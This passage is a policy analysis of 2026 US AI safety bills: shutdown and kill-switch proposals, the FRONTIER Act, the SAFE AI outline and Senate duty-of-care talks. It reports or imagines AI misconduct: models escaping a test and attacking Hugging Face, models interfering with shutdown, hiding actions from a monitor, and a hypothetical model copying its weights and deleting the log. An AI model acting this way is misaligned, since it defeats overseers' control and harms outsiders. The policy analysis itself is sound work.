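Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to two events that summer, the Hugging Face attack and the export controls on Anthropic's models. It fits neither well. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. DHS could argue that the test ended when the models got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that it was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The sponsors could resolve this by covering any incident that affects people or computers outside the company.

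Even with a clear rule, DHS would not have known which company to contact. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know whose models were responsible, and the bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. A shutdown order is useful only after someone has noticed the problem and traced it to a company.

In Anthropic's case, the government feared what hackers might do with Fable 5, but no deaths or large losses had followed, and the model had not escaped anyone's control. DHS would therefore have had trouble finding a covered incident, and the Commerce Department might have turned to export controls anyway.

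### Kennedy's request and Paul's objection

Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require companies that sell advanced AI models in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company, not a federal official, would decide when to use it. Kennedy feared that an AI system that could repeatedly improve itself might escape human control. He wanted to balance innovation and public safety, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

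He asked for unanimous consent because he saw no other way to pass anything soon. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that any larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably for the rest of the year. Other senators were no more hopeful. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press that week that members "never do anything until we have a holy heck moment", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

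Kennedy made his request on the Senate floor on September 16, and Paul objected. Paul thought Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements on it. He argued that AI would soon be everywhere in the economy and that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the programs that analyze prescriptions. He also warned that acting too hastily could kill innovation, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*.

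Paul offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he expected another study to cause further delay.

The next day Paul defended his objection, telling reporters that a single day on the Senate floor was a "crazy" way to write rules for a whole industry. Kennedy blamed his party more generally, saying there was "no appetite in my caucus to do anything", according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), a Fox News story.

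Paul had a good point about procedure, since unanimous consent leaves little room for amendments and a rule for a whole industry needs careful definitions. His case for more study was weaker, because the Senate's AI working group had already consulted experts at length in 2023. The worry about doctors depends on which systems a law covers. The House bill would not cover a hospital's prescription software unless it met the cost and revenue tests. But if that software ran on a covered model, it would stop working when the model did.

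Supporters of the House bill dispute that a shutdown duty would hold back innovation. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compared it to brakes, which let people drive fast. He predicted that companies able to monitor and stop their agents would win customers from those that couldn't. But if customers cared that much, companies would have good reason to build reliable switches without a law. The stronger argument for a legal duty is that some of the victims are outsiders, such as Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in that test and could not have demanded a better off switch.

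The headline *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) made the defeat sound more final than it was. Paul's objection only blocked passage by unanimous consent, and Kennedy could still seek a committee vote or try to attach his text to a larger bill.

### Whether a shutdown duty would work

Both bills depend on someone being able to reach the computers a model runs on. That is possible with a closed-weight model, which stays on computers that the developer controls or rents. Once the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, other people can run copies that the developer cannot switch off.

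The House bill only partly covers published weights. A cloud company that ran another developer's downloadable model and earned $500 million from it would have to be able to stop its own service. A developer that only posted the files would probably not be covered, and neither would a criminal with a copy. CISA would have to consider how developers release their weights when it updated its definitions, but no rule could retrieve files already on thousands of private machines.

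Lieu has responded that closed models are the pressing danger. In an August interview with CNBC, excerpted in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said that "advanced closed-weight models" were already breaking into other companies' systems. That is a good reason to begin with closed models, but the bill would protect people less as downloadable models gained the same abilities. Officials would have to look for dangers in downloadable models before release.

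A model might also copy itself. The bill treats unauthorized access to the weights as an incident, so DHS could act before a copy got out if it learned of the access in time. But a company could wait up to 15 days to report the access, and copying files takes far less time.

Shutting down a model can do harm if essential services depend on it. Suppose an ambulance service uses a frontier model to decide which crews to send, and DHS orders the developer to shut the model down after discovering that it hid some of its actions from a monitor. Unless the ambulance service has a backup, people with emergencies will wait longer. Wider use of a model increases the danger of both leaving it on and shutting it down.

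Lieu replied that the government would "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". DHS might suspend a few accounts or limit one capability without affecting the ambulance service. He contrasted this with the June export controls, under which officials could only do nothing or cause a shutdown that affected people around the world.

The bill's text only partly supports Lieu. CISA would have to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules, and consider whether companies should be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. But it would not have to require backups, and an earlier version might have the same fault. The bill also does not require DHS to try milder measures first, although a court could find a needless shutdown disproportionate. Lieu also compared shutdown orders to recalls of contaminated food and defective cars. But a recall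 usually removes a product gradually and leaves people with other brands to buy, while a shutdown would cut off all of a model's users at once.

In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with attempts to turn them off, so a switch that relies on the model's cooperation may fail when people most need it. To address this, the bill would treat such interference as an incident in its own right, so DHS could intervene at the first sign of it. A shutdown order would still need a mechanism that worked, such as cutting the machines' power or network connection. The bill lets CISA decide whether to require one in its rules.

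An administration could also use the power to shut down a model against a company it dislikes. The secretary of homeland security and the two officials the secretary must consult all serve under the same president. The bill defines loss of control so broadly that they could probably find a plausible incident in the records of almost any large developer. A company could lose a week of business before DHS answered its appeal, and some of its customers might never return. The public would have trouble judging the order, because the bill exempts companies' nonpublic reports from open-records laws.

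This fear is plausible. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use of its AI, and a few months later the Commerce Department restricted the company's models. Officials may have had sound security reasons for the restrictions, but outsiders would struggle to tell a safety measure from retaliation.

Lieu argued that officials already had this kind of power and had used it without proper rules. In June they had "to improvise with a blunt trade instrument", he wrote, with no defined risk thresholds. His bill would at least require a finding, a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and it would let the company go to court. But it would not repeal or limit the export-control power, so an administration that wanted to punish a company could use whichever law was easier. A narrower definition of loss of control and a faster court review would protect companies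 better than the consultation requirement does.

Kennedy avoids the danger of political abuse by leaving the company in control of the shutdown switch. But the company would then have to act against its own interests, since every hour of a shutdown loses revenue and alarms customers. The company would probably stop a model that was attacking its servers, though it might hesitate if the evidence was ambiguous and the likely victims were strangers.

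Lieu's office cited an AI Policy Institute survey in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their models. Both bills would require that, so the survey doesn't show which approach voters prefer or how many would want DHS to order a shutdown.

### Action up to December 2026

Lieu introduced the House bill, H.R. 9917, with Moran as its cosponsor. Five advocacy groups endorsed it then, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI. ControlAI's US director, Connor Leahy, added that the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI called for more work. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. No senator appears to have introduced a matching bill. Kennedy's bill could not easily serve as one, because he and Lieu disagree about whether the government should be able to order a shutdown.

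Lieu still hoped to pass the bill before it lapsed in January. On November 9 he told Bloomberg Government that Congress could do it in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. On November 18 House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, which he takes up on January 3, 2027. Broadband Breakfast noted that the post puts him among the leaders who set the House's agenda.

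At the December 1 event, Lieu said he expected a Democratic House to hold more hearings and votes on AI. Saxena reported that he planned to release a broader bill on safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year, and to let states set stricter rules than the federal ones.

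## The House bills on frontier developers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on July 23, 2026, the same day Lieu and Moran introduced their narrower shutdown bill. The act would make the largest AI developers publish safety plans, accept outside audits and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It would also stop states from imposing their own rules on those subjects. That provision drew the most opposition, and by November Trahan herself wanted to let states set stricter rules.

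Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and led the House's bipartisan AI task force in 2024, with Lieu as co-chair. He and Trahan both sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles many technology bills.

### From the June draft to the July bill

On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It was 269 pages long, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and only the first of its four parts dealt with frontier AI. The others covered the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana supported the draft, as did Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed it within hours.

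The sponsors had asked for comments before introducing any bills. Trahan remained open to changes but said she would not have started if she "didn't believe that something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

Seven weeks later they revised the part on frontier AI and introduced it separately as the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting). They cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and narrowed the limits on state law. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Franklin. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on LessWrong, guessed that the sponsors had originally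 included the other three parts to attract votes.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced the bill on July 21, the day OpenAI acknowledged that its models had attacked Hugging Face. A statement in the announcement cited the models' escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

### Which companies and dangers the bill covers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the developer. A company's duties increase with its size, measured over the previous 36 months and including its affiliates:

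| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment |

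The June draft counted as large only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The July bill covers developers that spend heavily but sell little. However, a laboratory that spent $3 billion on a model and used it only for its own research would still have only the basic duties, because it would have almost no revenue.

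The bill would put an under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of the rules. That official could raise but not lower the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. This is a serious flaw in the computing threshold, because better training methods are a reason to lower it. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The bill would not cover those models, and only Congress could extend it to them.

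Catastrophic risk has a precise definition in the bill. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
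- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore covers both misuse and loss of control. It excludes a fall in share prices, so causing a stock market crash would not by itself meet the definition. The harm must also come from a single incident. If criminals used a model for 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each, the total damage would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold.

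### What developers would have to do

A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework would have to explain how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, protects the model's weights from theft, and responds to incidents. It would also have to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, which many rules on product sales would not cover. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

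Every frontier developer would publish a report with its risk assessment results before or when it releases a new model. Developers could black out trade secrets and security details but would have to send the full version to the under secretary. Large developers would also send the under secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" after learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. They would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control. They also include a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk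 and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it.

Under this bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control. But the bill doesn't define that term, so a company could argue that it has lost control of a model only if it can no longer turn the model off.

#### Who picks the auditor

The bill would require two kinds of outside review, both by reviewers the company chooses and pays. Every large developer would have to hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor and the company could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that this auditor would not need a government license.

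This kind of audit would not show whether the framework was any good. A company that promised to test for biological weapons once a year, and did so, would pass even if it released a new model every month. Very large developers would therefore also have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the under secretary, to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The organization would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

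The evaluator would judge precautions by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. On a simple calculation, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits would pass despite a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. Economists often weigh risks this way, but here the company and its customers would receive most of the benefits, while strangers could suffer much of the damage. The calculation also doesn't work for human extinction, which has no agreed dollar value.

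An evaluator has a reason to be lenient because a paying client can take its business elsewhere. Credit-rating agencies faced the same pressure before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. The bill offers some protection, because an evaluator could lose its license if a model it approved turned out to be too dangerous. But it would also make licensed evaluators immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

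In its June FAQ, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan argued that private evaluators would be more agile than a federal regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that no independent private market for evaluations exists yet, so the government should do them first and hand them over gradually. The bill's timetable supports the group's concern. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large companies would then have a year after the first suitable evaluator got its license. If officials used the full 180 days, the assessments would not become mandatory until about 18 months after enactment.

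#### Penalties and the office in charge

Each violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. That maximum would be over a fifth of daily revenue for a company that had just qualified as very large, with revenue of about $4.6 million a day, and 2% for a company with revenue of $50 million a day. The US attorney general could sue to collect the fines, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the companies' reports.

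An evaluator could recommend repairs, and the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The evaluator would then give an opinion on whether the plan was good enough. If it wasn't, the under secretary would have no clear power under the bill to order the repairs without declaring an emergency.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, also on LessWrong, pointed out that the only basis for the under secretary's post is one line in the bill's definitions. The bill gives this official six months to write several major sets of rules but provides no staff and no money beyond registration fees.

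### When the government could stop a model

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the shutdown orders in the Lieu–Moran bill, these orders could come before any incident, and they could cover development and internal use as well as sales. They would also apply to modified copies of the model and, normally, to new models trained largely on its output.

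In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order without warning. It would last at most 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing within the department. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Disobeying either order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order before a final one was issued. A company could therefore lose more than a month of business to a mistaken order before any judge looked at the evidence. In return, the bill would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Had the bill been law in June 2026, officials probably could not have used export controls against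 Anthropic's models on that ground. They might have tried to do so by giving another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

The bill does not require companies to keep a model contained while they test it. After the Hugging Face attack, Subramanyam pressed for a committee markup in September and wanted to add language on containment, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

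### The dispute over state laws

For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States would have kept the power to regulate how people use AI. The July bill would preempt only state laws on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. But it drops the three-year limit, so preemption would last until Congress changed the law.

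The sponsors want one national rule mainly because companies build a model once and sell it in every state. If each state defined a dangerous incident differently, a company might have to send dozens of separate reports while its engineers were still trying to stop the problem. A single large state could also end up setting policy for the whole country, though people elsewhere had no vote on it. In their 2026 Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that the real choice was whether to "build a clear national framework".

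National security concerns partly support their case. Federal officials have classified knowledge of weapons that state regulators lack, so they are better placed to judge whether a model could help someone build one. This is a stronger argument for federal testing than for barring states from requiring disclosure, because states don't need classified knowledge to require it.

Trahan's FAQ added that state attorneys general would help enforce the law, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". The July text only partly supports this. State officials could sue, but their case would have to wait if the US attorney general sued over the same violation. A federal administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore delay a strong state case by filing a weak one. States also could not write their own rules to fill a gap in the federal ones.

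Opponents feared that Congress would replace working state laws with weaker federal ones. Sacha Haworth, executive director of the Tech Oversight Project, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. She thought it gave up state protections for children, civil rights and consumers and got nothing in return. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, appreciated the attempt but wanted states to keep leading. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation also criticized the draft's preemption.

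In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. But he judged it "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws, and he wanted Congress to fix it.

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticized the draft, endorsed the July bill, and Rep. Lori Trahan credited its objections with improving the text, according to a release archived by Capitol Releases. Her office's list of supporters, *What They're Saying*, also included AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill an improvement but still objected to preemption and said the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

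How much the states would lose through preemption depends partly on what they already require. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names three laws that preemption targets: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports, and to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The FRONTIER Act would be at least as strict on these points, with similar duties, a shorter normal reporting deadline and mandatory outside audits.

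Haworth's "ceiling" better describes the later effects. If a new danger appeared in 2028, California could not add a reporting duty for it, even if Congress did nothing. The quality of the federal rules would also depend on an official under the commerce secretary. If that official set very low minimum requirements for safety frameworks, state legislatures could not raise them.

The text creates three further problems for states:

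- Preemption of incident reporting applies to any AI model, while the federal duty to report covers only frontier models. A state could not make a developer report that it had lost control of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and the federal government wouldn't require a report either.
- Preemption would apparently begin on the day the bill became law, but the under secretary would have 180 days to set up the federal reporting system. For up to six months, developers might have no working system for reporting incidents to any government.
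- The bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, without defining the word. California could argue that its 2025 law was already old when Congress acted. The sponsors' summary points the other way, but a court would give more weight to the text.

But the narrower wording leaves states more room than critics of the June draft feared. It protects laws on children's safety, businesses' use of AI and the government's own purchases. A state could arguably still require developers to keep a working off switch, because that requirement doesn't concern disclosure, auditing or incident reports.

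A federal law could set a national minimum and let states go further, though companies would still face different rules in different states. Americans for Responsible Innovation favors narrow preemption with conditions. The Senate negotiators' September draft, like the FRONTIER Act, would override state laws.

### Trahan's revisions

House leaders did not bring the bill up before the election. On September 16, Trahan and Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who had cosponsored the nuclear-launch bill, led members of both parties in asking House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

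In October the journalist Shakeel Hashim compared the draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress with the FRONTIER Act. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), he called Anthropic's draft much weaker and worried that passing it would prevent stronger rules later.

On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan announced revisions that would make her bill stricter. The biggest would make federal rules a minimum, so that a weak federal rule could not block a stricter state law. This was a large concession to the bill's critics, because she had argued in June for a single standard with many enforcers. The change would also take away most of what companies stood to gain from the bill, because they would have to follow any stricter state rules as well as the federal ones.

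Her other revisions address weaknesses in the July text:

- The government would assign evaluators to companies. A company could no longer reward a lenient evaluator by hiring it again, although evaluators might still go easy on companies that could offer their staff better-paid jobs.
- Officials could issue corrective orders. They would no longer have to choose between accepting a company's inadequate plan and declaring an emergency.
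- The Commerce Department would get an Office of AI Security, so the under secretary would no longer depend on one line in the definitions. The office would still need money from Congress to hire people who can test frontier models.
- Companies would have to report near misses and cases in which models deceived their developers. The July bill covers deception only when it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the company makes that judgment first.

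More reports would help officials notice patterns, such as models at three companies trying the same trick. They could also overwhelm the office with minor cases, because AI agents often take shortcuts or describe their work inaccurately. The definition of a near miss will therefore be important.

Obernolte does not appear to have publicly accepted the revisions. The one on state laws would be the hardest for him to accept, because he and his cosponsors had presented uniform national standards as a main purpose of the bill. Trahan would need a committee or the full House to amend the bill, or she could introduce her own version. Since H.R. 9925 lapses in January 2027 unless it passes first, her revisions may matter more as a starting point for a bill in the next Congress.

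### The SAFE AI Act outline

Also on November 19, Beyer released an outline for a different bill with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They called it the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Beyer said they were seeking advice from experts and working with the committees responsible.

The three sponsors want developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties. Most of these ideas also appear in the FRONTIER Act, and the clearest difference from the July version is on state law. Jacobs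 called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", which is almost exactly the opposite of Haworth's complaint.

Maloy, a Republican, supported federal safety rules that would not preempt state law and wanted to leave room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Her position has a conservative basis, since Republicans have often defended state power on other subjects. But the House's Republican leaders had shown no interest in new AI rules of either kind.

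The outline also includes emergency authority to stop a model that poses what Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger". The July bill gives officials a similar power, but only against a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Jacobs's phrase could cover smaller disasters, such as a model about to shut down one hospital's computers. Her office also promised companies due process. The final text would have to specify how soon a company could go to court, one of the harshest points in the July bill.

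### One near miss under the three proposals

Suppose a very large developer uses an unreleased model, trained with more than 10^26 operations, to write software internally. One night the model tries to open the files holding its own weights to copy them to an outside server. A security program blocks the attempt before the model reaches the files. The model then deletes the record of what it did, but an engineer finds a backup copy the next morning. Nobody has been hurt, and no data has left the company's systems.

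Under the July bill, the company might not have to report this promptly. The model never gained access to the weights, and the company can argue that it kept control because its security worked. Deleting the record was deception outside a test, but it counts as a critical incident only if it demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. A cautious company would report what happened within 72 hours, but another might decide that a blocked attempt proves its safeguards are working and not report it.

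The attempt could still be discovered later, because the company would have to summarize the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and its evaluator would have access to its records. The evaluator might recommend that the company keep the model on computers with no outside connection. If the company refused, the evaluator could inform the under secretary, who might order another assessment. But the company could probably keep using the model as before unless the danger was catastrophic and imminent. If California had passed a law requiring companies to report blocked escapes, the state couldn't enforce it.

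Under Trahan's revisions, the company would have to report the attempt to copy the weights as a near miss and the deleted record as deception. An evaluator chosen by the government would examine the model, and officials could order the company to disconnect it from the outside network. California could also enforce its own stricter law.

Under the SAFE AI outline, the company would have a safety framework and a duty to report incidents, but whether a failed attempt counted would depend on how the final bill defined an incident. The emergency power would probably not apply on the first morning, because the security program had worked. If the model tried again the next night and got past the program, officials would have a much stronger case for stopping the model.

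## The Senate talks on a duty of care and a new AI committee

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, was negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. Their draft would make developers of the most advanced models take reasonable precautions against catastrophe and let the government block models it considered unsafe. The talks stalled before the election, and the senators do not appear to have published a text by early December. Senate Democrats have since begun to argue over which committee should handle AI when they take control in January.

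### From the 2023 bill to the new draft

Thune and Klobuchar introduced their first AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, in November 2023 with four other members of the Commerce Committee. The committee approved it on July 31, 2024, along with the three bills on voluntary testing. It lapsed the following January without a vote in the full Senate.

As introduced, that bill would have regulated AI according to how people used it. A company whose system helped decide who got a job, a loan or an apartment would have had to report to the Commerce Department on the system's design and safety. Under stricter rules for a few uses, such as running critical infrastructure, companies would have had to assess the risks and certify for themselves that they met federal standards. A chatbot that could explain how to make a pathogen would have faced the stricter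 rules only if someone used it for one of those purposes.

The new draft starts from the model's abilities instead. Aides told Roll Call that it built on the earlier bill, but the clearest thing they share is the Commerce Department's role. Cruz's committee oversees that department and would normally handle the bill first, so Thune and Klobuchar needed him. Cruz wrote on X that the three were working to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".

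### What reporters learned about the draft

The negotiators revealed little. Thune said that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without hurting the country's position in the AI race. Klobuchar said she wanted developers to work with government experts to "verify and test" their models. Almost everything else comes from unnamed Senate aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) gave the first account on September 11, and a second Reuters story added details three days later.

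| Provision | Who described it | What was unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Developers would have a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Senate aides and a lobbyist | Which precautions count as reasonable |
| The commerce secretary could demand proof of precautions and send government auditors to test products | A Senate aide and a lobbyist | What proof would be enough |
| The government could block the release of an unsafe model | A Senate aide and another person familiar with the talks | How much power officials would have |
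| Companies could challenge a block in federal court | A Senate aide and a lobbyist | Whether a judge would rule before or after the block took effect |
| States could not enforce their own laws on certain AI risks | Senate aides and a lobbyist | Which risks |

The accounts are consistent, but they describe a draft that was still changing, and people involved in a negotiation sometimes talk to reporters to influence it.

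A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Drivers owe one to pedestrians. No statute lists everything a careful driver does, but a driver who hits a pedestrian while reading a text has plainly broken the duty. A duty of care for AI could become stricter as safety methods improved, without a new vote in Congress. Relying on a filter against dangerous requests that was reasonable in 2026 might be careless by 2028.

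The drawback is that companies would not know in advance what the law required. Courts have decided enough traffic cases to make a driver's duty fairly clear, but they have almost no cases on AI catastrophes, and it would be foolish to wait for some. The commerce secretary's power to demand proof would help, because the secretary could use it before anyone was hurt. But the secretary would decide much of what the duty meant in practice, and one who didn't believe in the danger might never ask for proof.

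Suppose a developer reports that its new model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with a dangerous virus. Government auditors rephrase the same requests and get useful answers to 20 of them. The developer replies that no competitor does better. A court could find that the developer acted reasonably because it matched the rest of the industry, or that no reasonable company would sell such a model. Rozen's sources did not explain how the bill would settle the question.

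The duty, as the aides described it, covers how companies design products, and the blocking power covers their release. It is not clear that either would have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. Cruz and one of the aides gave nuclear and biological weapons as examples of danger, and these are cases of misuse rather than loss of control. The reports don't show that the negotiators had agreed on a duty to prevent loss of control, though they don't rule it out.

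Courts could get involved either before or after officials block a model. Officials might block it immediately and leave the company to sue, which is safer for the public if the model is dangerous. Or they might have to convince a judge first, which protects the company if officials are mistaken or are punishing it for something else. The FRONTIER Act takes the first approach in emergencies. Cruz later said he wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, which could mean courts or outside evaluators.

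### Demands from outside the talks

On September 16, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Thune, Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and the rest of the Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) signed and published the letter. Other signers included the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored his state's RAISE Act, signed as an individual, as did Daniel Kokotajlo and MIRI's Malo Bourgon.

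The signers wrote that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They mainly wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards. A duty of care only partly meets that demand, because the company first decides what is reasonable and officials or judges may disagree later, whereas a standard sets the requirement in advance. Standards are easier to enforce but go out of date faster. Congress could use both, with standards for dangers that testers understand well and a general duty for the rest.

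The coalition also wanted mandatory independent evaluations, both before a company used a model internally and before it released one. The draft would let the commerce secretary send auditors but, as far as the reports show, would not require it. The coalition directly opposed the negotiators on state laws, because it wanted states to remain free to go further than Congress.

The letter specifies no agency to write the standards, no compute threshold and no penalties. That probably made it easier for such different groups to sign, but it left most of the drafting to senators.

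#### Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, did not take part in the negotiations, although she had given feedback on the bill. In September she wrote on X that meaningful legislation would have scientists at the national laboratories test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. On October 7 she published her own framework, without legal text. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the framework's six principles, three of which concern standards, testing and accountability for frontier AI.

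NIST, the government's standards agency, would write enforceable standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would have to cover:

- cyberattacks carried out with AI;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of human control;
- automated improvement, and AI agents that escape from secure testing environments.

The list therefore includes both misuse and loss of control, and its last item describes what happened in the Hugging Face attack. Systems would get closer review if they had dangerous capabilities or could improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls. NIST would also write separate standards for open-source models.

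A developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met the standards. This requirement is close to the license in the 2024 Romney framework, except that an auditor would decide whether the model qualified. It is stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which requires audits but not a passing result before release. Developers update their models often, so a bill would have to specify which changes need a new audit. Companies might delay fixing security flaws if every small update needed one, but without any such requirement, a company could pass the audit with a cautious model and make it more capable a month later.

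Government and outside experts would also test models continuously. An anonymous Democratic committee aide told Roll Call how they might divide the work (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The aide said that testing whether models can help with a nuclear or biological weapon might need people with national security expertise, while an outside company might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape. This division makes sense because the first kind of test can depend on classified knowledge, and private groups such as Apollo Research already specialize in the second.

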